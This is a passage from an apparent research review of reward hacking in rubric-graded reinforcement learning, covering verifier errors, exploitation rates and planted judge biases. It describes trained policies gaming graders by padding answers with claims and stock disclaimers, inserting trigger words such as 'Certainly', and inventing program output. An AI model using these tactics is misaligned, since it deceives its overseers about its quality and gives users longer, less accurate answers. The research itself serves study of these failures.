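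A theorem in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) covers a benign case, in which training finds the policy closest to the original among those that satisfy the rubric at least a certain share of the time. This policy more often gives answers that satisfy the rubric but keeps their relative frequencies the same, so their unmeasured qualities don't change. Of two rubrics, the one whose satisfying answers are better on average then produces the better policy. This holds if that rubric is no easier for the original policy to satisfy, and if answers that satisfy the other rubric are at least as good as the original policy's average. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, because it can produce answers that the original policy would almost never have written.

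*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI training in general and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the policy divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, relative to goals the policy already shares with its designers. If w is a quality's true value and r its weight in the evaluation, the policy acts as if a covered quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)w.

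Suppose two qualities both have w = 1, but the evaluation covers only one of them, with r = 1. Let λ be 0.5, and let each quality grow with the square root of the effort put into it. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the policy puts 80% into the covered quality. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but their proof depends on the fixed budget. They also accept that an uncovered quality can "free-ride" on effort put into a related one, which weakens the effect.

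If longer answers caused the drop in quality, limiting their length might help. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this by halving the maximum answer length when training Qwen3-4B on medical tasks. Answers became 42% shorter, but quality barely improved. On physician-written criteria not used in training, the model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with the normal limit, and 27.1 with the halved limit. This does not fully rule out length as a cause, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as those the model gave before training. With the normal limit, they were four times as long.

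The researchers attribute this to criteria that differ in difficulty but not enough in reward. Correctly deciding whether a patient needs emergency care can earn the same reward as a reminder to drink water, which the policy can already produce reliably. To test this explanation, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In a related test on medical training prompts, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points.

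*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar danger in tasks with many steps. If the proxy gives even a small reward for an intermediate goal, the policy that maximizes the proxy may stay at that goal and never reach the final one. There is a comparable risk when a medical rubric rewards the dosing formula separately from the safe dose.

### What one more claim is worth

A hypothetical example shows how large a penalty for errors would have to be. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, each worth 0.05. The policy can add one more factual claim, which meets a new criterion with probability 0.3, whether or not the claim is true. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The claim is false with probability 0.1, and the verifier catches a false claim with probability 0.5, so the chance of a caught error is 0.05. If each caught error costs a penalty P, then:

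expected change in reward = 0.015 − 0.05P

Without a penalty, adding claims always raises the expected reward. Ten extra claims raise it by 0.15, so longer answers tend to score above their group's average. Adding claims stops raising the expected reward only when the penalty P exceeds 0.3, the value of six criteria. Existing penalties are much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues weight a pitfall slightly below one essential criterion. A penalty worth six 5-point criteria would be −30 on HealthBench's scale, which stops at −10.

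An error rate of 10% is realistic for some subjects. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each fact against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, about 10.5% of the facts in the extra 400 words lacked support. The same calculation gives 3.4% for descriptions of subjects like the Hendra virus.

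Zhao and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably. An error planted in the first sentence of a biography did not make the rest less accurate. Later additions are therefore more likely to be wrong than earlier ones, and assuming a constant error rate understates the harm of very long answers.

A good penalty would not discourage all claims. With P at 0.3, a claim still raises the expected reward if its chance of being false is below 10%, so the policy gains by leaving out only the more doubtful claims. To do that, the policy must be able to tell which claims are doubtful. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only correct answers often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because the reward does not penalize guessing. They had the model state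 its confidence and added a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. This improved calibration along with accuracy.

### Why one error criterion is not enough

A rubric could instead include a single yes-or-no criterion such as "contains no errors". This deters only the first detected error. Once the verifier finds one, the answer loses all the points for that criterion, and every further claim adds 0.015 at no risk. Criminal law has the same problem when a minor offence already carries the maximum sentence, because committing a serious one can't add to the punishment.

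The incentive weakens as the answer gets longer, even before the verifier checks anything, because a long answer probably already contains a detectable error. After n claims, the chance that the verifier finds no error is 0.95ⁿ. If the criterion is worth W, one more claim changes the expected reward by 0.015 − 0.05W × 0.95ⁿ. The table compares a criterion worth 0.6 with a penalty of 0.6 for every caught error.

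| Claims already in the answer | Chance of no caught error | Effect of one more claim, yes-or-no criterion | Effect of one more claim, penalty per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.0150 | −0.0150 |
| 5 | 77% | −0.0082 | −0.0150 |
| 10 | 60% | −0.0030 | −0.0150 |
| 14 | 49% | +0.0004 | −0.0150 |
| 20 | 36% | +0.0042 | −0.0150 |
| 30 | 21% | +0.0086 | −0.0150 |

With the yes-or-no criterion, each added claim increases the reward from the fifteenth claim on. Training would then tend to shorten short answers and lengthen long ones.

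Under GRPO, the criterion also has no effect when every answer in a group fails it. The biographies that Zhao and colleagues used to study planted errors had about 60 facts each. At the rates in this example, only 4.6% of answers with 60 facts would pass, and 69% of groups of eight would have no passing answer.

An all-or-nothing verdict can still work if nothing else in the reward favours extra content. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer 1 if it is consistent with evidence from a search and 0 otherwise, so an extra claim can never raise the reward. The policy may then say as little as possible, so the method also penalizes drift from the original model to preserve its correct answers.

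### Whether anyone can list the faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics contain so few negative criteria because an author can list the facts and warnings that should appear, but can hardly list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria had 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The difference between the two collections suggests that the imbalance is partly due to what rubric authors chose to write, and not only to what they could write.

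No rubric can list everything good that an answer might contain or every fault it might have. Omitting a fault can do more harm, because a good answer needs only some of the possible good content but has to avoid every serious fault. If a rubric omits a useful fact, the policy merely has less reason to include that fact. But if the rubric omits a fault that helps to raise the score, training can spread the fault to most answers.

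*CARMO* (2024) proves that for any finite set of criteria, some possible measure of quality has zero correlation with every weighted sum of them. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues treat this as a fundamental limit of fixed criteria and a reason to write new ones for each task. But the same reasoning applies to a rubric for a single prompt, as long as the possible answers far outnumber the criteria. The theorem also doesn't show that the uncorrelated measure resembles what users want, so it is little help in estimating how much a careful rubric misses.

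A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statement" needs no list of faults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar device in human contracts. A worker hired to move boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Contracts are incomplete both because drafters fail to foresee some cases and because courts could not verify others. A catch-all criterion solves the first problem, but the verifier must then establish what is true instead of looking for particular content.

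Wang and Huang make a different argument against overall judgments, that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback and leaves most qualities uncontrolled. But the weighted sum of 26 criteria is also a single number. The score needs to fall when a quality gets worse, and one number can do that for many qualities. In Wang and Huang's own model, a score that gave every quality its true weight would cause no distortion.

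The more serious obstacle is the cost of checking truth. According to Zhao and colleagues, an older method that checks facts against one Wikipedia page takes 40 seconds and costs 2 cents per answer, but it agrees with human checkers on only 70% of facts. Their own method agrees on 89%, but takes 7 minutes and costs 7 cents. A run like those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, with 64 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 300 steps, produces 153,600 answers. Checking them all with Zhao and colleagues' method would cost about $10,300.

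A verifier that relies on memory uses fewer resources but may miss more errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. If the detection rate in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty needed to stop the policy from adding claims would rise from 0.3 to 1.5, more than the reward for a perfect answer. Heavy penalties also do more harm when the verifier flags true claims by mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, a penalty of 0.3 lowers the reward for adding a true claim by 0.015 on average. This cancels the expected gain, so the policy would have no incentive to add even a claim that is certainly true.

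## When the verifier credits what is not there

A rising reward does not show whether the policy is improving, benefiting from a gap in the rubric, or getting credit for content that its answers lack. Researchers can isolate the verifier's errors by having a more accurate verifier apply the same rubric to the same answers. Any difference in score must then come from the verdicts.

### A weak verifier, a strong one and a panel

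To make this comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open-weight model, with all other settings the same. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored answers only for evaluation.

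Before training, they compared each verifier's verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject. The table gives each outcome as a share of all verdicts.

| Verifier | Subject | Agrees with panel | False credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
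| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The untrained model meets few criteria, so even when only 10% of verdicts are false credits, they make up a large part of its reward. In medicine, the panel gives the model about a quarter of the available points. Suppose that it meets 25 of 100 criteria. GPT-4o-mini misses about 7 of them, credits the other 18 and wrongly credits 10 unmet ones, so 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, are false. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 5 of 27, or 19%.

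### The exploitation rate

To follow these errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 25 steps and had it answer the same 300 test prompts. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the verifier marks as met now but did not mark as met 25 steps earlier. A new credit counts as incorrect if all three panel models reject it. The exploitation rate is then:

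exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

The table shows hypothetical verdicts on answers to the bicarbonate question from two successive copies of the policy.

| Criterion | Weight | Verifier, step 100 | Verifier, step 125 | Panel models that accept it at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met | 3 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | not met | met | 3 |
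| Explains why a partial correction comes first | 0.7 | not met | met | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | not met | met | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | met | 0 |

The three credits in the middle are new, and their weights total 2.4. Only the explanation, with a weight of 0.7, counts as incorrect, so the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.4, or 29%. The adjusted dose does not count because one panel model accepts it, and the base deficit does not count because the verifier's mistake there predates the new credits.

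With the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rates under the strong verifier and the starting rate under the weak one are close to what the calculation above predicts from ordinary errors. The science rates are higher than it predicts. The rise under the weak verifier is therefore the clearest sign of hacking, because ordinary errors at a constant rate would not produce it.

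Training with the weak verifier still had some benefit. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and kept almost all of its gain, although judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers.

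Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored both higher than the 7-billion-parameter model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

### How far to trust the panel

All these rates depend on the panel being right when its models agree. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the accuracy on passed and failed criteria so the more common verdict does not dominate. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

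However, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so the experts' verdicts give no reason to trust the panel over it when they disagree. Some of the credits counted as incorrect in the strong runs may therefore be correct. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they require a unanimous rejection. That holds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, which a score of 80 does not establish. The answers the experts judged came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the test does not show how well the panel judges answers from a policy trained against a verifier.

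The comparison between verifiers is more reliable than the exact rates, because it uses the same panel throughout and results on HealthBench support it. But each configuration was trained only once, so the results do not show how much the rates would vary between runs.

### Three ways to misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the verifiers gave incorrect credit. For each of 53,447 incorrect credits, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the verifier and the panel, then described the error in one sentence. A smaller model sorted these descriptions into three types of error. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

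| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Recommends about 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction comes first | Recommends 150 mEq without an explanation |
| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6% | States that correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous | Recommends a small first dose and a repeat blood test |
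| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Warns about overcorrection | Says that sodium bicarbonate can have side effects |

Most errors of the first type occurred when a criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. These made up 32.9% of all cases. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger verifier thus seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The analysis cannot identify cases where the panel was wrong, because GPT-5.4 was told that the verifier had been fooled.

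The verifiers made the first type of error despite an instruction in their prompt to return "true" only if an answer meets every part of a criterion. Judging each part separately and awarding the points only if every verdict is "true" avoids the problem without the drawbacks of partial credit.

The prompt made one exception: if a criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", an answer does not have to contain every item. An answer that names only alkalosis therefore meets the criterion "Names the risks of overcorrection, including alkalosis and low potassium". An author who wants to require both risks has to write "names both alkalosis and low potassium".

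Wording such as "states that" makes the second type of error less likely than "shows awareness of" does. For the third type, the criterion can name the closest answer that should not get credit, as in "warns about overcorrection; a general mention of side effects does not count".

Some requirements are hard to judge however well they are worded. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, found that most judges did poorly on criteria about format, persona, topic scope, general quality and task completion. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of criteria about the order of items. A program can check many format requirements instead. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared small graders with frontier models and found that they agreed more on whether a sentence was factually correct than on whether it was necessary. Criteria against padding may therefore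 need a stronger verifier than criteria against false statements.

The rubrics in these experiments had only positive weights. With a penalty criterion, the same three errors would lower the scores of good answers. For example, if the criterion is "recommends 780 mEq without warning about overcorrection", a verifier that accepts partial satisfaction would penalize an answer that recommends 780 mEq with the warning, and one that matches by topic would penalize an answer that mentions 780 mEq only to reject it.

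### Credit that survives deletion

Editing an answer can test directly whether a verdict depends on the required content, whereas a panel can only disagree with the verifier. Fan and Yoon (2026) ran such a test in *MetaRubric* on vacuous credit, their term for a high score on a criterion whose required information or action is completely missing. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

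The test used 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. In one, it removed everything that met the criterion but kept the general statements around it. In the other, a control, it removed general statements but kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
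|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 percentage points more than removing general statements did. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points.

These figures are not general error rates. In Mahmoud and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit in about 10% of medical verdicts, or roughly one in seven of the unmet criteria. The edited answers are much harder to judge because they still discuss the right topic in the right tone. Some of the original credit may also have been undeserved, in which case there was no required content to delete and the credit would remain. But a policy can learn to write answers that cover the topic and omit the substance, so the test is more relevant to training than to ordinary grading.

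A single false award can reverse an update. Suppose three answers to a prompt score 0.5 and a fourth scores 0.6, including 0.2 that the verifier gave it for asking a question it never asked. The average is 0.525, so GRPO reinforces the fourth answer and discourages the others. Without the false award, the fourth answer scores 0.4 and the average is 0.475, so all four advantages change sign.

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is present, and support whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

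credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent example, a judge might still mistakenly give 1 for satisfaction, but a coverage score of 0 would cancel the credit. Coverage alone is not enough, because an answer that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the requested item but does not satisfy a criterion that requires the correct number.

For a negative criterion, the scores measure how well the answer avoids the fault, and the lowest one again counts, so a single score indicating the fault is enough to remove the points. The rule is therefore strict about both omissions and faults, unlike the LexRubric prompt, which leaves faults unpunished in doubtful cases. A judge that flags faults too readily would do more damage under this rule.

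One weakness of the remedy is that the same judge gives all three scores. If it infers a question that is not in the answer, it may also give a high coverage score. Fan and Yoon also reword criteria during training, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", which removes the ambiguity that lets the judge make the inference.

In their tests with 4-billion-parameter models, the full method scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered its score by 1.2 points on HealthBench, about half of the gain, and by 2.6 points on a benchmark of dental X-rays. That comparison also removed a cap on the reward for answers with unsupported claims, so it does not isolate the effect of the three-score rule. Each configuration had only one training run.

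### Errors planted on purpose

Real verifiers make many kinds of errors at once, and no one knows the true score of an open-ended answer. Several groups have therefore deliberately added known errors to a verifier and observed what the policy learned.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute every correct answer. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid the format. Predictable false credit did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly sound calculations and then stopped improving, since nearly every answer already earned full reward. When the word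 was "python", the policy learned to write something like a program and make up its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Training collapsed with a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number, but only plateaued with one that accepted them on both sides, even though the second verifier made more errors. An agreement figure like 92% therefore does not show whether the remaining errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to trigger.

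How soon the policy finds such a pattern seems to depend on how often it already appears in good answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge. An answer gets a bonus of 0.5 if it has a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself, or a particular layout. The environment records the score without the bonus separately, so the researchers can see when the two scores diverge.

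The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They used the first 60 steps in each setting to compare how common the feature was in good and poor answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each dataset. Blessings in health answers and favoured words in instruction following were slightly more common in good answers, and hacking began by step 116. In the two settings without hacking, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely for GRPO to reinforce it.

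The bias toward self-praise did the most harm. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. However, the bonus applies to the whole answer, so CHERRL simulates a judge with a general weakness better than one that misreads individual criteria.

### A task with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task in which a program can score explanations exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and a language model explains the decision by citing the features behind it. The program checks all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true score falls if an explanation omits a needed feature or cites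 an irrelevant one.

One of the flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite nearly every feature, such as eight when three were enough. This verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another. Arunkumar and colleagues call this verifier optimistic, but it applied its rule correctly. The rule had no penalty for irrelevant features, so the failure is closer to an incomplete rubric than to a misread one.

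Two of their other verifiers did misread answers. One randomly misjudged whether the explanation cited each feature. With an error rate of 5% per feature, the true score still rose to 0.82, but with 15% it fell to 0.68 in one run and 0.65 in another. Each explanation involves ten judgments, so at 15% about 80% of explanations contain at least one misjudgment. Small error rates per criterion add up in the same way in a rubric with many criteria. The other verifier used Claude Haiku to identify the cited features. Training with it reached a true score of 0.87 in a single run, as good as training with the exact score.

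Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. This predicted the kind of failure but not its severity. Training with the verifier that rewarded padding lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the original experiment and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten repetitions with other software and models. A similar test suits rubric verifiers because GRPO cancels out extra credit given equally to every answer in a group, but not higher scores for worse answers.

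### Judges that reason before they score

A natural response to verifier error is to let the judge reason before it gives a verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference and trained smaller judges to imitate its overall scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges.

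Every judge that scored without reasoning led to reward hacking. Larger judges only delayed it, even at 14 billion parameters, and giving the 14-billion judge a rubric for each prompt did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving according to the reference model. Before training, however, the 14-billion judge with rubrics had agreed with the reference slightly more closely than the 8-billion reasoning judge had (0.897 against 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on a fixed set of answers therefore did not predict which judge's policy would keep improving.

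When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policy with the highest scores from the reference model had learned to get them with a general way of writing, without doing what the user asked. Changing the reference model's instructions did not stop this, and the same answers also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge. A rising score from a stronger reference model or a panel of three is therefore not proof of improvement, and people still have to read a sample of the answers.

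## Why an accurate verifier can still reward worse answers

A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, but it still applies the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore checked whether answers that score higher on an accurately applied rubric are also better answers. They had the three panel models compare the policy's answers from before and after training, once with the prompt's rubric and once without it.

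### The same judges with and without the rubric

The main comparison uses 500 prompts and the model trained in the medical run with the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel of three models judged answers with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The rubric-free judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall rating, which did not have to be the average of the five. They saw each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. The table shows their average ratings.

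| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges rated the trained model lower overall, by 0.74 points (Claude Opus 4.6) to 1.39 points (Gemini 3 Pro).

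Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judgments made with and without the rubric, prompt by prompt. They left out ties, which changes the percentages slightly and leaves 432 prompts. The majority of judges preferred the trained model on 86.3% of these prompts with the rubric, and the untrained model on 82.2% without it. The two majority judgments agreed on only 27.8% of prompts. On 70.4%, the majority preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. That share rises to 76.5% among the 255 prompts where the three judges were unanimous both times.

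The strong verifier gave some false credit during training, but this does not explain the reversal. In this comparison, the panel applied the rubric and still preferred the trained model.

The overall rating fell in all four runs, but it fell less with the more accurate verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger verifier thus removed 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science, although even the better science model won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes from the medical result that a better verifier does not fix a misspecified rubric. That conclusion is right only about the loss that remained with the stronger verifier.

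### Where the extra points came from

Presence-based criteria make up about 90% of the weight in these rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria further by what the judge has to check. The last column of the table shows each category's approximate contribution to the score, calculated as its weight times its change in satisfaction.

| What the criterion checks | Weight | Met before | Met after | Points added |
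|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

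The satisfaction rate for presence-based criteria (the first five rows) rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for absence-based criteria (the last two rows) fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Scores on the disclaimer criteria improved the most. These criteria have about a twelfth of the weight but supplied more than a fifth of the gain, and a stock sentence such as "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" can meet many of them. The policy also more often did things that negative criteria penalize, which lowered its score by 0.3 points, a tenth of what it gained from disclaimers.

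Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance in weight encourages the policy to add relevant-looking content with little regard for errors. But on these answers, the trained model gained 14.9 points on presence-based criteria and lost only 2.0 on absence-based ones, so absence-based criteria would need about 88% of the weight before it scored lower than the untrained model. Training with different weights would also have produced different answers, so this calculation does not predict the results of such training. It does show that the absence-based criteria in these rubrics detect very little of the decline that the rubric-free judges reported.

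### Longer answers with more false claims

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The number of factual claims rose, and so did the number of false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured these changes and the rubric score at eight checkpoints. They subtracted each prompt's average from its measurements and correlated what was left. Pooling the raw measurements would hide any tendency for errors to rise with the score on a given prompt, because hard prompts have both low scores and many errors. The correlations with length use 500 prompts, and those with claims use 200.

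| Satisfaction of | Length | All claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based criteria | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based criteria | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. But the share of claims that were false showed no relation to the number of these criteria met. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from the policy making more claims, rather than from it becoming less reliable on each claim.

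Longer answers could explain some of the fall in factual correctness, because the judges' scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5, one with three or four gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. Suppose that 5% of claims are false. An answer with 30 claims then contains 1.5 errors on average, and an answer 2.8 times as long contains 4.2. The longer answer's rating would be about 3 instead of about 5, with no change in accuracy per claim. The additional errors still matter to a patient who might act on any of the claims.

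Ryu and colleagues give an example from their own training run in which the model adds an error to a correct answer. The prompt asks for the work done by a force on a particle that moves once around a circle. The trained model correctly calculates 2π. It then adds a verification step, in which it wrongly says the force field is conservative, which would make the work zero, and finally repeats the right answer. The false statement lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

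The correlations do not show that presence-based criteria cause the added length. Subtracting each prompt's average removes the effect of its difficulty but not the effect of training. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, even if neither influences the other. A more direct test would compare several answers to one prompt from the same checkpoint, since GRPO acts on the differences between such answers.

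### Criteria that require an answer without errors

One row of the earlier table conflicts with the judges' ratings. After training, more answers met the criteria for being free of errors (39.1%, up from 36.2%), but the rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85. The same happened on HealthBench, where answers met such criteria more often (73.2%, up from 68.5%) but the rating fell by 0.42.

Coverage may explain part of the difference. These criteria have only 3.6% of the weight, and many prompts may have none, whereas the judges rated factual correctness on every prompt. The category may also include narrow criteria about a single point that the policy learned to get right. Another reason is that further errors don't change a yes-or-no verdict that is already negative, and nearly two thirds of the verdicts were negative before training. This can explain why satisfaction did not fall, but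 not why it rose.

The instructions also differ. The grading prompt requires a verdict on every criterion in one reply and includes no instruction to look for mistakes, while the rubric-free prompt requires the judge to count specific false claims and fabricated references. A model can miss an error with the grading prompt and find it with the rubric-free one.

The score on a catch-all criterion, such as one requiring that an answer contain "no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions", can improve while the number of errors grows. Ryu and colleagues tested catch-all criteria by adding two to every medical rubric. One required every claim to be correct and supported, and the other required every part of the answer to be necessary. The resulting policy scored 3.76 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 for the policy trained without them. Conciseness improved only from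 1.14 to 1.85.

Two criteria among about two dozen have little influence, so giving them more weight might have had a larger effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a single criterion that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, and gave it between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of all the other criteria. After training, the score on physician-written criteria was 34.2 with this criterion and 26.0 without it, both far below the untrained model's 54.1. But the criterion affected length more than errors, and a stronger model that reviewed a sample of the judge's negative verdicts on the untrained model's answers rated about half of them unwarranted.

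### A second rubric can miss the same loss

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench prompts with the same trained model and found a weaker version of the pattern. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 67.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 56.7% when judging without it. Completeness rose by 0.84, conciseness fell by 1.38, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose by 8.7 percentage points, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria barely changed (−0.3).

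They consider the smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That balance may explain why the two kinds of judgment agreed more often, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, since the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. The ratings more likely fell less because answers to these prompts became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

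The ordinary HealthBench score nevertheless rose by 9.6 points over the same run. A developer who trained on one set of rubrics and tested on a separate, physician-written set would have seen a clear improvement. Ryu and colleagues found an even wider gap. After training with the standard reward, their model's coverage of HealthBench criteria rose from 13.4% to 25.9%, but a judge without a rubric preferred it to the untrained model only 7.1% of the time. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics based on survey articles, coverage rose from 48.3% to 64.4%, but the judge preferred the trained model only 16.1% of the time.

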